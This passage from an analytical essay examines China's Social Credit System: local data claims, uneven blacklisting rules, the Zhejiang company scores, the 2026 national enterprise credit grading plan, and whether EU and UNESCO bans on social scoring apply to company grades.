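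Drinhausen and Brussee described participation in these schemes as fully voluntary, which was not true of Rongcheng before it revised its rules in 2021.

### Seventy records a head, or two

By mid-2020 the 28 model cities claimed to have gathered 10 billion pieces of data, or more than 70 per resident, according to Brussee's September 2021 article *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*. The MERICS study, however, had estimated no more than one or two pieces of real credit data per person, with 1.94 in Rongcheng, 1.58 in Wuhu, 0.13 in Suzhou, 0.04 in Suqian and 0.03 in Weihai.

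If Rongcheng had claimed the average of 70 pieces per resident, only about one in 36 would have been a credit record. The comparison is rough because MERICS took its numbers from local news reports, and for Suzhou and Weihai it could only work out what share of residents had any credit data. The 10 billion pieces may also include records about companies. But even if the estimate for Rongcheng were five times too low, credit records would make up only a seventh of the claimed total. Most of the rest was presumably data that Drinhausen and Brussee called low-quality or irrelevant to social credit.

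Local officials benefit from reporting big numbers, which make them look good and can help them get promoted. Anqing, a city in Anhui province, claimed that almost 400 departments were feeding data into its system, but Brussee found that one department made 90 percent of the uploads. In nearby Hefei, many departments uploaded no more than a hundred pieces of data a week.

Brussee also noticed that cities that gathered more data seemed to blacklist fewer people and companies. He gives no calculation, and 28 cities are a small sample, so the pattern is only tentative. It fits his other evidence that the amount of data a city reported was a poor guide to how strictly it enforced the law.

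### Why the rules were flexible and uneven

The central government set broad aims for the Social Credit System but never clearly defined "credit". It left the details to 47 institutions and their local counterparts, which could issue their own rules. An agency with a new priority could therefore declare a certain offence untrustworthy and use the existing blacklists and sanctions to enforce this, without waiting for a new law or database. This made the system flexible, but it also fragmented it, because every agency and city could do the same and the rules came to differ from place to place.

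The authorities quickly adapted social credit to Covid-19. On 17 February 2020, Xiamen announced social credit penalties for companies that hoarded goods, raised prices or sold fake masks, Trivium reported. Other cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine, refused to have their temperature taken or hid trips to badly affected areas. The authorities also loosened the rules by giving debtors a grace period and treating companies that withheld wages more leniently.

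Some of the listings were hard to justify. Drinhausen and Brussee found that a few cities had blacklisted people merely for not wearing a mask. Anqing listed a resident for "causing panic" after they posted a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected Covid-19 patient. Zhengzhou put every hospital assigned to treat Covid-19 patients on a red list, rewarding them for following instructions. Chinese media criticised several of these decisions as arbitrary and unrelated to credit.

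Ordinary regulation was just as uneven. Under Jiangsu's environmental ratings of 2019, a factory started with 9 points out of 12 and lost a point for six months if it received a warning. It could also face higher prices for electricity and sewage treatment. Under Wuhan's trial rules of 2016, the same factory would have started with the full 100 points, and a warning would not have lowered its score. Ningbo allowed its environmental officials to blacklist a company for any violation that they "believed" belonged on the list.

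MERICS also worried that penalties were disproportionate. It wrote that companies that had failed to pay small fines, "in one case just 600 CNY", had ended up on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on billion-yuan loans. The notes cite a Wuhan court notice about a debt of 593.55 yuan. Its headline refers to people banned from leaving the country, so the debtor was probably a person, not a company. The concern about proportion still holds, since a travel ban is a harsh penalty for a debt of less than 100 dollars.

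Central authorities issued new guidelines to prevent the worst excesses. As Drinhausen and Brussee summarised them, "severe untrustworthiness" now required a serious breach of the law that also threatened health and safety, disrupted the market or involved failing to perform national defence duties. Under that definition, authorities probably couldn't list someone for not wearing a mask. The guidelines might not protect the debtor in Wuhan, because the draft that Trivium read also covered people who disobeyed court orders. In December 2020 the State Council confirmed that local authorities could still add their own rules.

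The most serious abuse in the study took place in Inner Mongolia in 2020. Officials there threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school when the authorities imposed teaching in Mandarin. Drinhausen and Brussee took the case from a Los Angeles Times report, and they do not say whether officials carried out the threats.

The case also shows a weakness in their method. A database of published rules and blacklists is unlikely to record an official who threatens a family with a listing, because if the family gives in, no listing follows. None of the model cities was in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang or Tibet, where the government puts most pressure on ethnic minorities, and most of the provincial documents came from richer regions. The study therefore gives better evidence of how the system dealt with debtors and companies in eastern and central China than of how officials elsewhere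 might use it for political ends.

### Police surveillance and the limits of automation

The Chinese leadership sees the Social Credit System as one part of data-driven governance, which aims to govern through data that agencies collect and share. Apart from court rulings, most of the system's information comes from a much wider set of programmes for supervising businesses, including emissions monitors and video inspection of the catering industry. Beijing promises that data-driven governance will bring citizens less red tape and safer products, and presents it as superior to Western democracy.

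The police run surveillance programmes that are separate from the Social Credit System and far more invasive. Skynet and Sharp Eyes are camera networks, Police Clouds combine data on individuals, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform is used for mass surveillance in Xinjiang. MERICS described a "relatively clear division of labour" between these programmes and the Social Credit System, which works in the open and punishes breaches of the law. The police programmes often operate covertly and outside legal limits.

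The police also had incompatible standards and data that did not move between regions, but they made faster progress, with close help from technology companies. The government had kept those companies' data out of the Social Credit System because it feared a backlash, although it hired them to build some of the platforms. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, likewise wrote in Schweizer Monat that the reality of social credit had always been "more prosaic" than its reputation, and that it was not the most dangerous of China's technology projects.

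In practice, officials did not always respect this division. The threats in Inner Mongolia used social credit for a political purpose. Officials also misused the pandemic health codes, which local governments and technology companies had introduced separately from the Social Credit System. Wang describes how officials in Henan province gave red codes to people who were planning to protest over a banking fraud in 2022, so that they could not travel. Only a few low-ranking officials were demoted. The case shows that the stated purpose of a government database does little to prevent misuse.

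Drinhausen and Brussee expected the Social Credit System to keep depending on human decisions, and they cited a change in the law as support. The revised Administrative Penalties Law passed on 22 January 2021 and took effect on 15 July, according to NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 41 requires agencies to mark electronic monitoring equipment clearly, publish its location and review what it records, according to the English text in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). Agencies cannot use unreviewed recordings as evidence for a penalty. MERICS took the general message to be that "automation is not the way forward", at least for social credit.

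Under Article 41, officials would have had to review the meter's data before they could fine the factory owner in Meissner's forecast. But MERICS's conclusion is too broad, because the article concerns evidence for penalties and does not cover software that rates companies or decides which of them to inspect.

Chinese legal scholars have read Article 41 more narrowly. Li (李), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, distinguished cameras that collect evidence automatically from platforms that impose penalties automatically, and pointed out that the article covers only the cameras. Yu (余), in *交警非现场执法的规范构建*, traced its main elements to traffic-camera rules that began with a 2003 law. A driver caught by a camera can accept a warning or a fine of up to 200 yuan through an app, without dealing with an officer. Lawmakers were regulating automation that the traffic police already used every day, which gives little reason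 to think they wanted to abandon it.

The evidence that officials made the decisions in 2020 is strong, because both Trivium's technical documents and MERICS's local data support it. The evidence for the prediction that this would continue was much weaker. Wang found that Chinese law still did not expressly ban or authorise automated decisions by government agencies, and that agencies were already automating part of their work. Wang believes the privacy law gives citizens a right to refuse decisions made without any human involvement, including those made by the state, but nobody had yet gone to court to enforce that right.

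## Company ratings and the debate on algorithmic governance, 2022 to 2026

While Beijing was removing penalties from cities' scores for residents, it kept grading companies. Brussee noted in February 2022 that the State Administration for Market Regulation, which supervises businesses, would start to classify companies nationwide on a scale from A to D over the next three years. The grade determined how closely inspectors watched a company, but a bad grade did not put the company on a blacklist.

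Brussee explained the scheme in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Vincent Brussee* (2023). The regulator estimates how likely a company is to break the rules and how much harm that would do, so a food producer counts as riskier than a producer of classical music. It was also exploring less obvious indicators, such as the chief executive's age and social media posts about the company. Brussee thought a poor classification could still be serious, because inspectors might start to act on things they had previously ignored.

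### What Zhejiang's scores measured

Zhejiang was the first province to publish scores for its companies. In the China Quarterly article *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2023), Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt collected the scores, as of 1 July 2021, of all 531 Zhejiang-headquartered companies listed on mainland stock exchanges. Companies could score up to 1,000 points across five categories.

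| Category | Maximum | Average of the 531 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 80 | 79.5 |
| Finance and taxation | 195 | 189.6 |
| Governance | 90 | 88.6 |
| Compliance | 450 | 436.0 |
| Social responsibility | 185 | 70.8 |

In the first four categories, companies lose points for things like unpaid taxes, accidents and fines. In the last, they start from zero and earn points for red list entries, government awards, donations and volunteer work. A company that obeyed every rule but did none of these would therefore get 815 points, which is a "good" rating but below the 850 needed for "excellent".

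None of the 531 companies scored above 935, so when Brussee wrote that Alibaba had the highest possible score, he probably meant the top rating rather than a full 1,000 points. About 74 percent of the listed companies had that rating, so the rating would have been little help to an inspector choosing between them.

Lin and Milhaupt then used a linear regression to find out which kinds of companies scored higher. They had data on executives only up to March 2018, which limited the regression to 414 companies. The model controlled for size, age, industry, city and market valuation. They counted a company as politically connected if a director or the chief executive had held certain government or Party posts at division level or above. Of the companies, 54 percent met this definition.

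Connected companies scored about 10.5 points higher than otherwise similar ones. State ownership, profitability and the share of independent directors made no significant difference to the total. Companies with more debt scored lower. Lin and Milhaupt write that a 1 percent increase in the debt ratio lowers the score by 50.8 points, but their ratio averages 0.43, so the coefficient implies a drop of about half a point for each percentage point.

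They attribute the advantage of connected companies to the social responsibility category, but their breakdown supports this only weakly. Social responsibility accounted for about 4.5 of the 10.5 points, a figure significant only at the 10 percent level. Compliance accounted for about 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The data therefore cannot show whether connected companies gained from awards and donations, from cleaner records or from lenient officials.

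Ten points would also rarely have changed how the province treated a company. Apart from blacklisted firms, Zhejiang tightened supervision only for those rated "fair" or "poor", meaning they had fewer than 750 points. Only 11 of the 531 companies scored that low.

### National rules without a national law

In November 2022 the central authorities published a draft law on the Social Credit System. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, notes that even this draft did not clearly define social credit. According to the law firm CMS, the draft would have restricted credit reports to information listed in a national catalogue but did not address unifying the ratings. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the draft as not enacted in January 2026, and CMS knew of no progress by April.

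Local governments have continued to make their own social credit laws. Kuo counted 20 provincial ones, and in July 2026 Liaoning province approved a regulation for the city of Chaoyang that covers individuals as well as companies.

In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System, which again called for the law. The Opinions require a basis in law or local regulations for any measure that takes away rights or adds duties. However, a central policy document is enough to create a blacklist, and the Opinions themselves announce new ones for the property market, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts.

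The Opinions also allow local governments to rate individuals and use the ratings as a reference for rewards, but forbid them to use private information or information unrelated to credit. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) observed that there was still no comprehensive social score, but that citizens were no better protected from state control either. The Opinions go further for companies, calling for a comprehensive evaluation system based on government grades.

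### The plan of March 2026

The State Council's General Office issued the plan for this system on 29 March 2026. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. Under the plan, the government grades a company's record of legal compliance (public credit evaluation), while credit bureaus, rating agencies and trade associations separately judge how likely the company is to default (market evaluation).

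The NDRC gives companies an overall public grade. Ministries and other industry regulators then produce separate grades for their own fields. They must include the NDRC's result among their indicators, but they decide how much weight to give it. The standard scale runs from A to D, and companies must be re-evaluated at least every 12 months. Regulators have to publish their rules.

In a 2019 notice, the NDRC reported its first evaluation of 33 million businesses and sent the results to the provinces as a basis for supervision. That evaluation left existing local and industry ratings in place. Under the 2026 plan, a local government needs the national regulator's approval to run its own industry ratings where no national rules exist. Regulators have until the end of 2026 to remove local ratings that ignore the national rules.

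Suppose the NDRC gives a road-building company a D because of unpaid fines and repeated safety violations. (The plan leaves the exact thresholds to the evaluation rules.) The NDRC sends the grade to the transport ministry and to local governments, and Credit China can publish it. The transport ministry may then give the company a B, C or D as a road builder, but not an A, so the company cannot get the benefits that officials offer A-rated firms.

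If a company's industry grade is also low, it can expect closer supervision, and officials will take the grade into account when they hand out subsidies and awards. Its bank may charge more interest, and a customer may prefer a bidder with a better grade. The plan encourages banks and customers to use the grades but does not oblige them to. It forbids officials from using the grades to justify unlawful market barriers or to withhold public services a company is legally entitled to. The plan does not blacklist companies for getting a D.

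If the company thinks the grade is wrong, it can appeal to the department that issued it. The department must deal with the appeal promptly, but the plan sets no deadline and provides for no independent review. If the grade is right, the company has to pay its fines, correct the safety problems and apply for credit repair.

In 2017, Ohlberg and colleagues found no uniform rules for credit repair. National measures took effect on 1 April 2026. Their opening articles make repair a right unless a law or central policy rules it out. According to CMS, the most serious records stay public for at least one year and usually no more than three, while mid-level records stay public for three months to a year. Authorities usually do not publish minor records.

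Once the minimum period is over, the road builder applies through Credit China, which passes the application to the agency that recorded the offence. If the agency approves the application, the record disappears from public view, other agencies stop using it, and the regulators grade the company again. Credit bureaus and rating agencies also have to update their evaluations.

### How far the plan had got

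Much of the grading in 2026 took place under older schemes. Li (2026) reported in *Market entities' credit performance up* that the tax authority had graded 54.67 million businesses by June and classed 47.11 million of them as creditworthy. About 14 percent got an A. According to CMS, the tax authority used five grades (A, B, M, C and D) and customs used three, so neither matched the plan's standard scale. The market regulator was still publishing its own index of company credit, according to the Belt and Road Portal (2026).

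There were some signs of national industry rules. In May 2026 the transport ministry circulated draft measures under which it would rate firms on major highway construction projects across the country, along with their managers and technicians.

The central authorities also monitor cities' work on social credit. The indicators for 2026, set out in *《城市信用监测预警指标（2026年版）》责任分工*, give a city one point for each of five national policy documents that it reposts on a website. The March plan is not one of the five. Cities earn further points for uploading companies' water, electricity and medical insurance data. These indicators are better evidence that cities collect data than that anyone uses it to grade companies.

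CMS wrote in April 2026 that companies did not yet have a unified total rating, but that it expected one later. In 2017 Meissner had not ruled out such centralisation, and in 2019 Conrad and Meissner thought a "meta-score" was coming. The NDRC's overall grade partly fulfils these expectations, but it covers only legal compliance, and the industry grades continue alongside it. At the start of December 2026, the deadline for removing unauthorised local ratings had not yet passed.

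### What "algorithmic" means here

Algorithmic governance means steering behavior through rules that software applies to data, with or without a human decision. In social credit, this can mean that officials keep digital records, software grades companies by fixed rules, or software imposes penalties automatically.

Digital records exist, though MERICS warned that "digital" could mean anything from uploading a spreadsheet to analysing big data. Grading by fixed rules also exists. Once Zhejiang had set its points, a computer could add them up, although an official had decided on each of the fines behind them. The market regulator's risk classes could go further if they use social media posts to predict offences, but Brussee wrote that the regulator was only exploring this.

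There is no good evidence that software in the Social Credit System both detects a company's offence and punishes it. Backer expects "sometimes automated" decision-making to play a critical role in the new company grades. The plan provides for shared data, indicators and grades but does not mention automatic penalties. Its closest provision to one is the rule that a company with a D cannot get an A in its industry rating, which only limits another grade.

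Some sanctions are partly automatic. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) criticises the "semi-automated" imposition of disproportionate punishment on individuals. For example, after a court decides to list a judgment defaulter, a booking system can refuse to sell that person a ticket without anyone looking at the case again. MERICS was right to stress that people made the decisions to punish, but people do not necessarily consider each consequence.

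### Three rival readings

Lin and Milhaupt see the company scores as the possible start of "surveillance state capitalism", in which the party-state uses data to tighten its control over companies, whoever owns them. Officials could adjust the scores whenever the Party's priorities changed, and managers might then put their scores ahead of profit. They say this depends on accurate data and effective use by local governments, which they call "a significant 'if'".

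MERICS's findings on missing records and manual work are good reason to doubt that this condition had been met. Zhejiang's scores also came from ordinary government records, and connected companies had only a small advantage. Lin and Milhaupt could reply that the 2026 plan makes the grades matter more, since regulators will consult them when awarding subsidies. The plan also lets agencies use other information from their work if it reflects a company's credit. Whether this will reward political loyalty depends on which indicators the NDRC and the ministries choose. If donations and government awards count nationally, as they did in Zhejiang, Lin and Milhaupt's case will be much stronger.

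*From Datafication to Data State*, which is about citizens, defines a data state as one that can comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control people through data, "leaving them little room to defend their autonomy". The article argues that China could become one if the Social Credit System combined its three functions (financial credit rating, regulation and the promotion of official values) and connected them to other government data programmes. On this view, the fragmentation that MERICS found is only a stage in the system's development, and a harmless-looking database can become dangerous once officials link it to others.

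According to the article, the system appeared to have met its institutional and infrastructure targets by the end of 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps that Trivium and MERICS found in the central database. The article's argument about the future does not depend on this point. The 2025 Opinions make data-sharing the rule and withholding data the exception. MERICS also expected integration, and wrote that the party-state wanted to combine and analyse its data to consolidate the Party's rule. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely the government is to merge the three functions. The Opinions treat company grades and personal rewards separately, which suggests that the government had no plan for such a merger in 2025.

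Brussee explained why merging everything into one score might be useless as well as difficult. If a restaurant pays its taxes perfectly but has a filthy kitchen, a combined score might put it in the middle, at 500 out of 1,000, which would mislead both the tax office and the food inspector. This is a strong argument against relying on the NDRC's overall grade alone, but a weaker one against the 2026 plan, which keeps the industry grades separate.

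*The Social Credit System as a New Regulatory Approach* (de Filippi, 2019) instead describes social credit as a shift from law to regulation by software, economic incentives and social pressure. Whereas a judge has to apply a law to the facts of a case, a score reduces conduct to what a machine can count, so people improve their numbers and may ignore the purpose behind them. De Filippi also thought that scores took effect automatically and that citizens had little or no means of appeal.

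This was largely wrong as an account of Chinese citizens in 2019. It treated scoring as common to all the city pilots and relied partly on press reports and rumours about junk food, video games and the wrong friends. The argument about incentives fits companies much better. The road builder with a D has a financial reason to improve its grade even if no official punishes it, which is close to the "self-restraint" that Meissner described. Zhejiang gives points for donations and the cities give points for reposting documents, both of which are easy to count. The remaining objection is that companies mostly gain or lose points for obeying or breaking existing laws, and can now appeal, so the grades supplement the law more than they replace it.

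### Brussee's book and later research

Brussee worked at MERICS from 2020 to 2023, according to Leiden University's *Vincent Brussee*. His book *Social Credit: The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire* came out in 2023. According to a review by von Blomberg (2023), also titled *Social Credit*, the book blames the slow progress on a vague central plan, an administrative hierarchy that often hindered data sharing, and China's habit of letting localities experiment, which works badly when databases need common formats. Brussee predicted that digitisation would continue slowly while company risk classification expanded. The 2026 plan fits the prediction about risk classification, although it came from the State Council and gave the leading role to the NDRC, not the market regulator.

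Adam Knight (2025) reached a similar view in *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden dissertation defended in March 2025. Knight compares China's data-driven governance to improvised jazz and calls Western coverage "far more 'Black Mirror' than the system itself". But Knight takes the Party's technological ambitions seriously, and describes a vision that often clashed with local interests when officials tried to carry it out.

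MERICS had meanwhile shifted its research towards other forms of control. In *Serving the People by Controlling Them*, Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey (2025) examined how the Party was reinserting itself into daily life. The readings of the 2025 and 2026 documents are by Backer and CMS, not MERICS.

### Do bans on social scoring cover company grades?

Social scoring means rating people on their conduct or traits and treating them better or worse because of the rating. The European Commission proposed banning some forms of it in 2021. As Kuo explains, the proposal applied only to public authorities, and the Council and the European Parliament later extended the ban to private companies.

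The final version of the ban, Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate people or groups over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

A company is not a natural person, so an ordinary company grade falls outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm this in principle, with an exception for a company score that combines ratings of individuals and directly affects those individuals. In Zhejiang, only 40 of the 1,000 points depended on the records of a company's key personnel, so the score was mostly a rating of the company itself.

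The transport ministry's draft is a harder case because it would rate individual managers and technicians. But it would rate them on their work in road construction, so the "unrelated context" test would be difficult to meet. A travel ban for an unpaid debt looks more like what the EU wanted to prevent, but it follows from a court's listing rather than a score. The AI Act's recitals also exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, which may describe much of the grading in China. The Act does not, in any case, govern how a Chinese ministry grades companies in China.

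China also supported UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states adopted in November 2021. It states that AI systems should not be used "for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Brussee remarked that China's support must have puzzled people who believed in the citizen score. The recommendation is not binding and does not define social scoring, but it is concerned with human rights, so it probably does not cover company grades either. China's support is consistent with MERICS's finding that there was no national citizen score. It is weak evidence of the government's intentions, because Chinese police were carrying out mass surveillance in Xinjiang, which the same sentence of the recommendation rejects.
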